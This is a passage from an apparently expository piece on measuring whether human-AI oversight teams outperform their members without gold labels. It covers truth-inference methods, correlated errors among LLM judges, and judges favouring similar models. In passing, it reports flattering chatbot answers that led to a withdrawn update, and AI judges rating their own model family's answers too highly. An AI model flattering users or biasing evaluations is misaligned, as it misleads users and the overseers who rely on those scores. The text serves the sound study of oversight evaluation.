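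There are two good reasons to accept this. First, people's quick reactions often conflict with what they want after thinking about it. Users favourably rated the flattering answers that helped lead OpenAI to withdraw its 2025 update, but many people who enjoy flattery in the moment would not choose an adviser who flatters them. Second, value judgments depend on facts. Someone who wants to be healthy may approve of a medical answer because it seems to protect their health, then change their mind on learning that the treatment is dangerous, even though they value their health as much as before.

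An AI can also change what people approve of. If it persuades someone to like its answer, their approval doesn't show whether they would have liked it otherwise. But people also learn from good arguments, so a change of mind isn't always a sign of manipulation.

A defender of human authority can reply that none of this makes the AI the authority, because the person who regrets an earlier choice is still judging by their own values, with better information or more time to think. This suggests using the person's considered verdict as the standard. Suppose someone quickly marks 100 AI-drafted letters as acceptable or unacceptable. A week later, they read the same letters carefully, with the relevant facts but without seeing the earlier verdicts or any AI's opinion. If their considered verdicts match their quick ones on 85 letters, an AI's predictions on 80, and their quick verdicts with AI help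 on 90, the team has beaten both members by the person's own standard.

The person would have to make the quick, unaided verdicts before the assisted ones, or use different letters for each, because seeing the AI's opinion first could affect both sets of verdicts. A third reading some weeks later would show how stable the considered verdicts are. If many change again, they may be too unreliable to measure a gain of 5 points, or the person may not have a settled preference for the team to discover.

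This test works less well when an output affects other people. A rater who decides whether a chatbot's political answer is fair has authority over their own values but not other users' values. An organisation could ask a representative group for considered verdicts, but it would still have to decide whom to include and how to treat a minority that strongly objects. More accurate raters can't settle those choices. Once the organisation has made them, it can test whether a team follows the resulting standard better than its members do alone.

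## Can accuracy be inferred from votes alone?

How often two judges agree limits how accurate they can be but doesn't determine their accuracy. Adding a third judge can make it possible to infer accuracy from the votes alone, if all three err independently and do better than chance. Independent judges agree more often than chance only because their answers depend on the truth, so the amount of agreement among the three shows how accurate they are. Truth inference builds on this idea.

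### Three judges and a square root

Take yes-no cases in which half the correct answers are "yes", and judges who err equally often on both kinds. Write every "yes" as +1 and every "no" as −1. A judge's answer multiplied by the correct answer is then +1 when the judge is right and −1 when the judge is wrong. Over many cases, this product averages

a = 2 × accuracy − 1

A judge who guesses has an *a* of 0, a perfect judge has 1, and a judge who is right 80% of the time has 0.6.

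Nobody can calculate *a* directly without the correct answers. But anyone can multiply two judges' answers together, which gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The correct answer drops out of this product because its square is always 1:

(answer 1 × truth) × (answer 2 × truth) = answer 1 × answer 2

If the judges err independently, the left side averages a₁ × a₂. The average product of their answers, r₁₂, must therefore equal a₁a₂. In the same way, r₁₃ = a₁a₃ and r₂₃ = a₂a₃. Multiplying r₁₂ by r₁₃ and dividing by r₂₃ leaves a₁ squared, so

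a₁ = √(r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃)

In a constructed example, three judges are right on 80%, 70% and 90% of cases, so their *a* values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 62% of cases, 1 and 3 on 74%, and 2 and 3 on 66%. The average products for these pairs are 0.24, 0.48 and 0.32. The formula gives √(0.24 × 0.48 / 0.32) = 0.6 for judge 1, which is the correct accuracy of 80%. The same calculation gives the correct 70% and 90% for judges 2 and 3.

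Judges who were right on only 20%, 30% and 10% of cases would agree with one another exactly as often as judges who were right on 80%, 70% and 90%, because reversing everyone's answers doesn't change who agrees with whom. To choose between these two solutions, we have to assume that the judges are better than chance.

With 1,000 cases, the estimate for judge 1 has a standard error of about 2.1 points, compared with 1.3 if all 1,000 had gold labels. If the assumptions hold, the votes are therefore worth about 350 gold labels for this judge, and they require no expert time.

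*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used this solution to combine noisy automatic labels for training data. With more than three judges, it estimates a judge's accuracy from every suitable set of three and takes the average or median. Each pair of judges in a set must err independently. If different sets give one judge very different accuracies, some of the judges probably share errors.

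*Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) added confidence intervals to error rates estimated from disagreements and tested them on three real datasets. Online workers compared photos of athletes, other workers answered questions about images, and students graded one another's assignments. The researchers repeatedly picked three people at random, estimated their error rates, and compared the results with an answer key. On the two image tasks, the intervals contained the measured error rate at least as often as the stated confidence level. On the grading task, they contained it slightly less often than that, but only at confidence levels below 70%.

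The method worked even though people made more errors on hard cases, which violates independence. This is weaker support than it seems, because the answer key for one image task was the workers' own majority vote, and the photo task had only 48 cases. With 48 cases, the standard error in the example above would be about 10 points, so an interval could contain the right answer despite a sizeable bias.

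### When one answer is more common

The simple formula can fail badly when most outputs are sound. Judges who each flag 5% of outputs at random agree on 90.5% of them, so the average product of any two judges' votes is 0.81 and the formula gives an accuracy of 95% for each judge. If 5% of outputs are faulty, each judge's real accuracy is 90.5%.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, use the covariance instead. This is the average product minus the product of the two judges' own average answers. Each random judge's answers average 0.9, so the covariance is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, which correctly indicates that the judges know nothing. For judges *i* and *j* who err independently, the covariance equals

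(2πᵢ − 1) × (2πⱼ − 1) × (1 − b²)

Here π is a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty outputs the judge flags and the share of sound outputs the judge passes, and *b* is the difference between the shares of sound and faulty outputs. Because the last factor is the same for every pair of judges, the covariances rank the judges by balanced accuracy even if nobody knows how many outputs are faulty. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) shows how to calculate each judge's two error rates separately once *b* is known.

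Three judges' votes can also provide *b*. The seven unknowns are the share of faulty outputs and two error rates for each judge. Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes, and since the shares of the patterns must add up to 100%, seven of the shares are independent and give seven equations. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) solves these equations exactly. There are again two solutions, and choosing between them requires an assumption, such as that the judges are mostly right.

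Corrada-Emmanuel tested this with small neural networks that predicted from census records whether people had a job, training each network on different records and different facts about people to make their errors nearly independent. In one test, 2,000 of 20,000 people had no job. The exact solution estimated 1,776, while a majority vote of three networks gave 3,583. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many of the people without a job each network classified correctly.

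| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share recognised | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| Estimate from the votes | 49% | 61% | 75% |
| Estimate if the majority is always right | 49% | 82% | 85% |

The estimates also improved the answers. Labelling each record with the more probable answer gave 1,720 errors, compared with 3,003 for the majority vote and 2,000 for assuming that everyone had a job. But one estimate was still 6 points too high, even though the experiment was designed to suit the method.

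### The Dawid-Skene loop

Dawid and Skene developed the best-known method of truth inference to estimate errors in patient records (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, 1979). It handles any number of judges and possible answers.

Their model has two sets of unknowns. One is how common each correct answer is. The other is a table for each judge, which gives the chance of every answer the judge might give for each correct answer. Once the correct answer to a case is fixed, the judges answer independently. For a yes-no case, the chance of seeing a particular set of votes is therefore

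(share of cases where "yes" is correct) × (each judge's chance of voting this way if it is "yes")
+ (share where "no" is correct) × (each judge's chance of voting this way if it is "no")

where the judges' chances are multiplied together. The method looks for the shares and tables that make all the observed votes most likely. Ipeirotis (2011) describes the search in four steps:

1. Guess the correct answers, for example by majority vote.
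2. Treat the guesses as an answer key and calculate each judge's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to work out the correct answers again, giving reliable judges more weight.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the results no longer change.

After the first round, step 3 gives each possible answer a probability, and step 2 counts a judge as partly right when the answer is uncertain. Statisticians call this kind of loop expectation-maximization (EM).

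The three judges from the first example show how it works. The majority vote is the answer key in the first round.

| Estimated accuracy | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 85% | 77% | 89% |
| Second round | 82.4% | 72.4% | 87.8% |
| After many rounds | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The first round overestimates the accuracy of judges 1 and 2 because the loop counts them as right whenever they outvote judge 3. The loop then calculates how likely they are to be right in these cases. If the first-round accuracies were correct, the probability that the two are right would be proportional to 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.11, and the probability that they are wrong to 0.15 × 0.23 × 0.89, which gives them a 70% chance of being right. As the estimates improve, this chance falls to 51%, which means that judge 3's vote is almost as strong evidence as the other two votes combined.

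Ipeirotis used the method to find careless workers among those paid to rate websites for adult content. One had marked almost every site, including pornographic ones, as suitable for a general audience. Comparing that worker's answers with those of nine others revealed the problem without an answer key.

The loop can settle on the wrong solution, although Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". Each round makes the observed votes more likely under the model, but the loop may stop where small changes no longer improve the fit, even though a very different solution would fit better. This is more likely when the loop starts from a poor majority vote. Parisi and colleagues got better results by starting from a vote weighted by their covariance method.

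*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reports that on small datasets, the loop often estimates an error rate as exactly 0% or 100%. In one example, five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients on a four-point scale. Each anaesthetist's table has 12 unknown rates, so some rates depend on very few patients. To keep estimates away from the extremes, Pullin and colleagues start from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time, which counts for roughly as much as eight ratings.

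Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, proves that when AI judges score outputs on a scale, the Dawid-Skene method can need several times as many cases as a model that uses the order of the scores. Dawid-Skene ignores that order, so it has to learn separately that a judge is less likely to confuse 1 with 5 than 4 with 5.

Other extensions allow for some cases being harder than others. Ahn describes one called GLAD, which replaces each judge's table with an ability level and gives each case a difficulty level. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, also estimate how well each case separates good judges from poor ones and how easy its answer is to guess.

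### Two judges and two groups of cases

Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) showed that two judges can be enough if they judge two groups of cases. Their judges were medical tests. Two tests on one group of people produce four patterns of results, which supply three independent facts, but there are five unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of people with the disease. A second group supplies three more facts and adds only one unknown, its own share of people with the disease, which brings the total to six facts and six unknowns.

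The method requires the disease to be more common in one group than in the other. Hui and Walter's example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They had results for 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis.

Why this works is easiest to see when the groups differ this much. Hardly anyone in the school district had tuberculosis, so when only the Tine test was positive, the result was probably a false alarm. In the sanatorium, when only the Tine test was negative, it had probably missed a case. Simply counting these disagreements gives estimates of 1.7% for the share of healthy people the Tine test wrongly flagged and 3.4% for the share of sick people it missed. The full method gave 1.6% and 3.1%, and it also works when the groups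 differ less.

Hui and Walter could check part of the result because laboratory cultures had confirmed tuberculosis in 362 patients. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. The agreement is encouraging, but the cultures couldn't confirm the false alarm rates. Hui and Walter also say that independence is reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The Mantoux and Tine tests are both skin tests, so they are much more alike.

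An organisation could apply the method to a human and an AI who both judge outputs from a weak model and a strong one. Each judge's error rates would have to be the same for both models, but the strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Mixing the outputs and splitting them randomly in half wouldn't work, because both halves would contain about the same share of faulty outputs.

### Assumptions that are hard to check

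All these methods assume conditional independence, judges who are mostly better than chance, and enough judges or groups of cases to determine the unknowns. The basic versions also assume that each judge's error rates stay the same from case to case. With three judges, the votes provide seven independent frequencies, just enough to calculate the seven unknowns, so no data are left to check the result.

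Some failures are still obvious. If the formula gives a judge an accuracy above 100%, either the assumptions are wrong or there are too few cases. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that the exact solution can also produce a share of faulty outputs that no whole number of cases could match, which proves that the errors weren't exactly independent. But this check can flag even harmless correlations, and it misses some correlated judges.

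With a fourth judge, the votes contain more data than is needed to estimate accuracy under the assumption that judges err independently. The extra data can be used to check that assumption, but the checks may flag the wrong judges. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Assuming independence made those two look better at detecting the disease than they were, typically by about 9 percentage points. Standard checks identified the right pair in only 10% to 12% of the simulated datasets, and flagged the two tests that were actually independent in 50% to 65%.

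Votes can fit the model perfectly and still give the wrong accuracy estimate. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers sound confident, and three judges each pass 90% of the confident answers and flag 90% of the others. Their votes are otherwise independent. Each pair of judges then agrees on 82% of answers, and the three-judge formula gives every judge an accuracy of 90%. But if tone matches correctness only 60% of the time, each judge is right on just 58% of answers. The 90% is their accuracy at recognising a confident tone. More votes from these judges would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 58%.

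AI judges are especially likely to cause such problems. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note that AI judges often share training data, designs and instructions, and that ignoring this overlap can produce confident wrong answers. Some statistical models allow for dependence, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that different versions can fit the same data well and still give different estimates of accuracy.

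### Why the team cannot be the third judge

An organisation that wants to evaluate an oversight team already has three sets of verdicts: the human's, the AI's and the team's. It can't use the three-judge formula on them, because the formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and the team's verdicts depend on those of its members.

In this constructed example, the human is right on 70% of cases and the AI on 80%, and their errors are independent. The team copies the AI on 90% of cases, chosen at random, and the human on the rest. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79%, slightly below the AI's.

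The average product is 0.24 for the human and the AI. For the team and the AI it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.924, and for the team and the human it is 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.316. The formula gives the team an *a* of √(0.924 × 0.316 / 0.24) = 1.10, which means an accuracy of 105%.

| | True accuracy | Three-judge formula | Dawid-Skene loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70% | 64% | 66% |
| AI | 80% | 92% | 96% |
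| Team | 79% | 105% | 100% |

The formula treats all agreement as a sign of accuracy, including agreement that comes from copying. The team agrees with each member more than the members agree with each other, as a very accurate judge would.

The Dawid-Skene loop hides the impossible figure. The team always sides with at least one member, so its verdict is the majority of the three. If the loop starts from a majority vote, the team's verdicts become the answer key and the team scores 100%. Step 3 then weights the team as if it were never wrong, so later rounds change nothing. Any team that only chooses between its members' answers would get the same score, however badly it chooses.

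The formula can also be wrong without producing an impossible figure. Suppose another team copies the AI on 60% of cases and the human on 10%. On the other 30%, it makes a new judgment that is right 70% of the time, with errors independent of both members' earlier ones. This team is 76% accurate, 4 points below the AI. The formula estimates 96% for the team and 88% for the AI, which are both possible values but show an 8-point gain.

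The comparison fails because of who acts as the referee. Dividing the formula for the team by the formula for the AI leaves

a(team) / a(AI) = r(team, human) / r(AI, human)

The team therefore ranks above the AI whenever the human agrees with the team more often than with the AI. A human who helps decide the team's verdicts will often agree with them more than with the AI's, whether or not the team is more accurate.

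### Using an outside judge

A judge from outside the team can solve this problem if the judge's errors are independent of both the team's and the AI's. The average product is then the judge's *a* times the team's *a* in one comparison, and the judge's *a* times the AI's *a* in the other. If the judge is better than chance, whichever of the team and the AI agrees with the judge more often is more accurate.

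Suppose the outside judge is right on 75% of cases. In the example with the 79% team, the judge agrees with the team on 64.5% of cases (75% × 79% + 25% × 21%) and with the AI on 65%. The AI correctly ranks ahead, but its one-point lead shrinks to half a point, just as it does with an imperfect expert panel.

Treating these agreement rates as accuracies would underestimate the accuracy of both the team and the AI by about 15 points each. Walter and Irwig warn against the same mistake in medicine, where researchers may be tempted to assume that a senior clinician is always right.

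If the human, the AI and the outside judge all err independently, the formula can recover the real figures. The outside judge's average product is 0.2 with the human and 0.3 with the AI, and the human's with the AI is 0.24. The outside judge's *a* is therefore √(0.2 × 0.3 / 0.24) = 0.5. The outside judge's average product with the team is 0.29, so the team's *a* is 0.29 / 0.5 = 0.58, which is an accuracy of 79%. The team's votes aren't used to estimate the outside judge's accuracy, so the team's copying doesn't distort that estimate. Ranking the team against the AI requires less independence, because the human and the AI may share errors with each other.

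Using the outside judge instead of gold labels requires a larger study. For an 80% chance of detecting the one-point difference, the study would need about 3,000 cases with gold labels or about 11,900 with the outside judge. The judge would only have to read the cases where the team and the AI disagree, which are 3.8% of the total. That is about 450 cases, compared with about 110 disagreements in the gold-label study. If the judge were right only 60% of the time, the study would need about 25 times as many cases as with gold labels.

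If three outside judges are each 75% accurate and err independently, their majority verdict would be right on 84% of cases. The study would then need only about 6,300 cases, but the judges would have to give about 720 verdicts in total. If enough cases are available, having one judge read more of them would take fewer verdicts.

Finding an independent judge is harder than finding a reasonably accurate one. Parisi and colleagues suggest that advisers who haven't communicated, or algorithms that use different principles or sources of information, may be nearly independent. For code, the outside judge could be a set of tests that neither the team nor the AI has seen. For factual claims, it could be a person who checks the original documents without seeing anyone's verdict. Another language model would be a risky choice because leading models are often wrong on the same questions.

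As with an expert panel, even a small bias that the outside judge shares with the human can reverse the result. In 10,000 cases, the team and the AI would disagree on about 380, with the AI right on 240 and the team on 140. The judge would side with the AI on about 215 and with the team on 165. If the judge shared some of the human's misconceptions and sided with the team on 25 of those 215 cases instead, the AI's lead would disappear.

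## How much do shared errors distort the answer?

Adding judges helps only if the new ones make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine AI models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer served as the gold label.

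Kohli calculated how strongly the errors of every two judges were correlated. The correlation is 1 if two judges err on exactly the same items and 0 if one judge's errors don't help predict the other's. The average was 0.391. The same adjustment that applies to repeated judgments by one person turns this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is their average correlation. The nine judges provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, so averaging their votes reduces random error only about as much as averaging two independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the number of effective votes above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

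Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets of 1,000 items. The last column shows how accurate a majority vote would be if each judge's accuracy stayed the same but their errors were independent.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
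| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better chatbot answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. An organisation without gold labels wouldn't have known which judge was best, so a panel may still be safer than picking one judge.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been with independent errors. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, so about one unanimous verdict in 11 was wrong, instead of about one in 5,000.

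Some of these errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous sentences, since the gold label is only the most common human answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes.

Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. Models from the same company were only slightly more alike than models from different companies, with average correlations of about 0.44 and 0.39. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

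More complex ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. The Dawid-Skene loop scored 70.7% on MNLI, below a simple majority. Across the four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent. A method that gives less weight to correlated judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

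### The effective number depends on what is measured

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran a similar test with 32 mostly newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The larger panel still provided only about two effective votes by Kohli's formula.

That formula counts a judge as wrong for giving a minority answer, even if the panel's votes split exactly as people's do. Li and colleagues therefore added two other measures. One is the number of randomly chosen people needed to match the distribution of human answers as closely as the panel does. The other is the number of people needed to produce errors as varied as the panel's.

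| What is measured | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (effective votes) | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Closeness to the distribution of human answers | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Variety of errors | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

(The judges of toxic comments were a different set of 32 models.)

The first row is the relevant one for an organisation that needs a single correct verdict, and the second for one that wants to know how opinion divides. The third row can be misleading by itself, because a panel's errors can be both varied and large. For the second measure, Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would raise the MNLI figure only from 2.30 to 2.39.

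### AI judges favour models like themselves

Shared errors also affect which systems an AI judge rates highly. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between models with a metric related to Cohen's kappa that uses the models' accuracy to calculate how much they would agree by chance.

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they err independently, they are both right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they should agree on 65.3%. If they instead agree on 75%, they exceed chance agreement by 9.7 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity of 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

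Nine models, working without an answer key, judged 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions. Every judge tended to approve more answers from models similar to itself, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. With that control, the correlation between similarity and approval ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

In one comparison, approval rates put two models in the wrong order. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

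A judge can favour a related model without recognising it, because a judge that makes the same error will mark that error as correct wherever it appears. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The models they studied are now old, but the results from the newer panel of 32 give no sign that the problem has gone away.

### What this does to a comparison between a team and its members

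An outside AI judge that resembles the team's AI will give the team higher scores for following that AI. Suppose a human is right on 70% of 1,000 cases and an AI on 80%, with independent errors. Their team overrules the AI on 100 cases, correcting it on 70 and introducing a mistake on 30, so the team is 84% accurate.

The table shows how often two possible outside judges would agree with each of them. Both judges are 80% accurate, and neither is especially likely to repeat the human's errors. One errs independently of the AI, while the other repeats 60% of the AI's mistakes.

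| | True accuracy | Agreement with the independent judge | Agreement with the similar judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| AI | 80% | 68% | 84% |
| Team | 84% | 70.4% | 80.2% |

The independent judge ranks all three correctly. The similar judge puts the AI almost 4 points ahead of the team, although the team is really 4 points ahead. It sides with the AI on 42 of the 70 cases where the team was right to overrule it, and on 27 of the 30 where the team was wrong to.

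The similar judge also overstates how much the human gains from the AI. By its scores, the team leads the human by 18 points, but the true lead is 14. An organisation using this judge might conclude that people do much better with the AI's help, but that the AI would do even better alone.

A team that copied the AI every time would score 84% with this judge and beat the more accurate team. If the organisation used these scores to train its raters, it would teach them not to correct the AI. In this example, if the judge still errs on 10% of the cases that the AI gets right, the team's measured lead disappears once the judge repeats about a third of the AI's mistakes, well below the 60% overlap.

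### Choosing judges that err differently

The most accurate judges don't necessarily make the best panel. Li and colleagues compared every possible panel of five or seven judges from their pool of 32. On all four datasets, some other panel was both more accurate and more varied in its errors than the panel of the most accurate individuals. Replacing one or two judges on the panel of top individuals raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and variety by 25% to 56%. The judges removed ranked among the top six individually, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower.

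The gains in accuracy may be partly luck, because Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items. The smallest gain was one item in 1,000. Finding these replacements also requires gold labels, so an organisation would have to choose its panel on a labelled task and hope that the same judges complement one another on the unlabelled task.

Adding a person may help more than adding another model. By Kohli's formula, a tenth AI judge like the others would raise the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 2.21. A person whose errors were unrelated to those of the nine models would raise it to 2.62, more than any number of similar AI judges could provide. A real person's errors will overlap somewhat with the models', if only because some items are hard for everyone. The formula also doesn't account for differences in accuracy, so a careless person could raise the number of effective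 votes and still make the panel's verdicts worse.

Kohli estimates that ten human raters would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three language datasets. These figures are probably too high for people, since the gold labels came from the same human answers. Kohli also drew each simulated rater's labels separately from the pool of answers, so the estimate couldn't account for misconceptions that some raters share across many items.

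### Building the dependence into the model

Instead of looking for independent judges, researchers can estimate how the judges depend on one another. Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose particles influence their neighbours. Each judge has a number *h* for its own tendency to flag an output. Each pair of judges has a number *W*, which is positive if they tend to flag the same outputs and zero if there is no link between them. For outputs of one kind, such as faulty ones, the chance of a particular set of votes is proportional to

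exp(sum of *h* over the judges who flag + sum of *W* over the pairs who both flag)

Sound outputs have their own values of *h* and may have their own values of *W*. The researchers estimate all these values from the votes, using a loop like the one in the Dawid-Skene method. If the links between judges are the same for faulty and sound outputs, the best rule is a weighted vote whose weights account for those links. If the links differ, the amount of agreement can also help show whether an output is faulty or sound.

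Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that ignoring links between judges' votes can cause errors that remain no matter how many judges vote. Suppose half of all outputs are faulty. On a sound output, the judges vote almost independently, and about 30% of them flag it by mistake. On a faulty output, they tend to vote together. About 90% of the judges flag the fault on four out of five faulty outputs, but only about 10% do on the rest.

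Each judge is better than chance, catching 74% of faulty outputs and passing 70% of sound ones. But for a fifth of the faulty outputs, only 10% of the judges flag the output. A method that assumes independence classifies these outputs, which make up 10% of all outputs, as sound. Adding judges only increases the probability it assigns to that wrong answer. A method that accounts for the shared errors can classify them as faulty, because a sound output would be flagged by about 30% of judges. With enough judges, it would make almost no errors.

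The Ising model also did well on real data. Six AI judges assessed whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was correct. The version of the model with separate links for each kind of output was right in 90%, 79% and 68% of cases, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that assumed the judges erred independently.

These gains are larger than most that Kohli found from other ways of combining votes. Kohli expected the same limit to apply to methods that allow for shared errors, but did not test this one and used different tasks. The results also measure the accuracy of the combined verdicts, so they don't show whether the model correctly estimated each judge's accuracy. Comparing a team with its members requires those individual estimates.

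The model needs several judges because it has many unknowns. With separate links for faulty and sound outputs, six judges have 43 unknowns, and their votes provide 63 independent frequencies. Four judges have 21 unknowns but provide only 15 frequencies, so researchers would have to assume that some links are zero or equal.

### What simulated patients show

Medical researchers have studied how shared errors affect estimates of a test's accuracy. They simulate patients, so they know who has the disease and each test's true accuracy. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) simulated five tests on groups of 500 patients. Four were similar blood tests, and the fifth, a laboratory culture, erred independently of them.

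When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients, an analysis that assumed independent errors was most wrong about the culture. The culture correctly cleared 99% of uninfected patients, but the analysis underestimated this figure, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 8% of the simulated datasets. This was probably because, when only the culture detected an infection, the four negative blood tests made its result look like a false positive.

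The same thing could happen to a human expert who votes alongside four similar AI judges. If the AIs all miss a subtle error and the expert catches it, the analysis may count the expert's correct verdict as a mistake.

Treating the culture as a perfect reference distorted the results even more, making the blood tests look 10 to 20 percentage points worse at correctly identifying uninfected patients than they were. Allowing for shared errors among infected patients when there were none reduced precision by at most 2%, so Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for them even when researchers are unsure whether the tests depend on one another.

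The usual checks for dependence tend to flag the wrong tests, so it is risky to allow for dependence only where the data seem to reveal it. Okkaoglu and colleagues show why with an example of four tests that are each 90% accurate. Two of them share errors and agree on 87% of patients, while every other pair agrees on 82%. If an analysis assumes independence, the extra agreement raises its accuracy estimates for those two tests and lowers them for the other two. It then predicts that the other two will agree on only 79% of patients. They actually agree on 82%, so the check flags them as dependent even though their errors are independent.

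The checks identified the right pair in some cases where the independent tests were much more accurate than the others. Checks designed only to detect a problem with the model, without identifying a pair, also did better, but even the best missed the problem in about a quarter of the datasets.

Collecting more data made the wrong estimates look more certain. Across all simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true sensitivities of the two dependent tests about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, that fell to about 5%.

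Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested models that include links between pairs of tests, much as the Ising model does. A model with the correct links was usually much less biased than one that assumed independence, but some bias sometimes remained. In simulations based on childhood tuberculosis, the correct model overestimated the sensitivity of two tests by about 7 percentage points on average with 2,000 patients, and by less with 5,000.

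Researchers who don't know which tests share errors can include every possible link between tests and have the model pull the weak ones towards zero. This worked almost as well as knowing the right links when tests shared errors only among people with the disease. When tests also shared errors among healthy people, the calculation reached a stable answer in only 78% of runs, and those answers were more biased.

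### The same votes can imply different accuracies

A more flexible model can't solve the problem if several explanations fit the votes equally well. In an invented example, three judges answer yes-no questions, and "yes" and "no" are equally common and equally difficult.

| | If errors are independent | If errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 63% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 10% |
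| Two right, one wrong | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| One right, two wrong | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| **Accuracy of each judge** | **90%** | **80%** |

In both columns, the judges all agree on 73% of cases and split two to one on 27%. Each pattern of votes is as common under one explanation as under the other, so collecting more votes could not show which is true.

Adding judges rules out some explanations of the data but usually leaves several. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) examines medical tests without a gold standard. According to a summary of this work by the NIH, the US medical research agency, estimates of a test's accuracy depend on how researchers assume the tests are related, and the data can hardly ever show which assumption is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a 2021 paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common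 forms of dependence between tests are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

Keddie and colleagues found a real example when they reanalysed results from 320 hospital patients in Thailand tested for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Their estimate of the share of infections that a culture detects depended on which patients they assumed the blood tests shared errors on.

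| Where the blood tests share errors | Infections the culture detects |
|---|---|
| Infected patients only | 60% |
| Uninfected patients only | 74% |
| Both | 67% |

The model that allowed shared errors in both groups predicted the test results best, but the other two predicted them almost as well. A difference of 14 points is much larger than the gain most oversight teams could hope for, so anyone who relies on one such model for the comparison could easily pick the wrong winner.

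### How a few gold labels help

Gold labels can distinguish between explanations that fit the votes equally well. In the example with three judges, the two explanations differ only in how often a unanimous verdict is wrong. Suppose experts label 50 randomly chosen unanimous cases. If the judges err independently, the experts will probably find no errors. If the judges share errors, the experts should find about seven, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 1,000.

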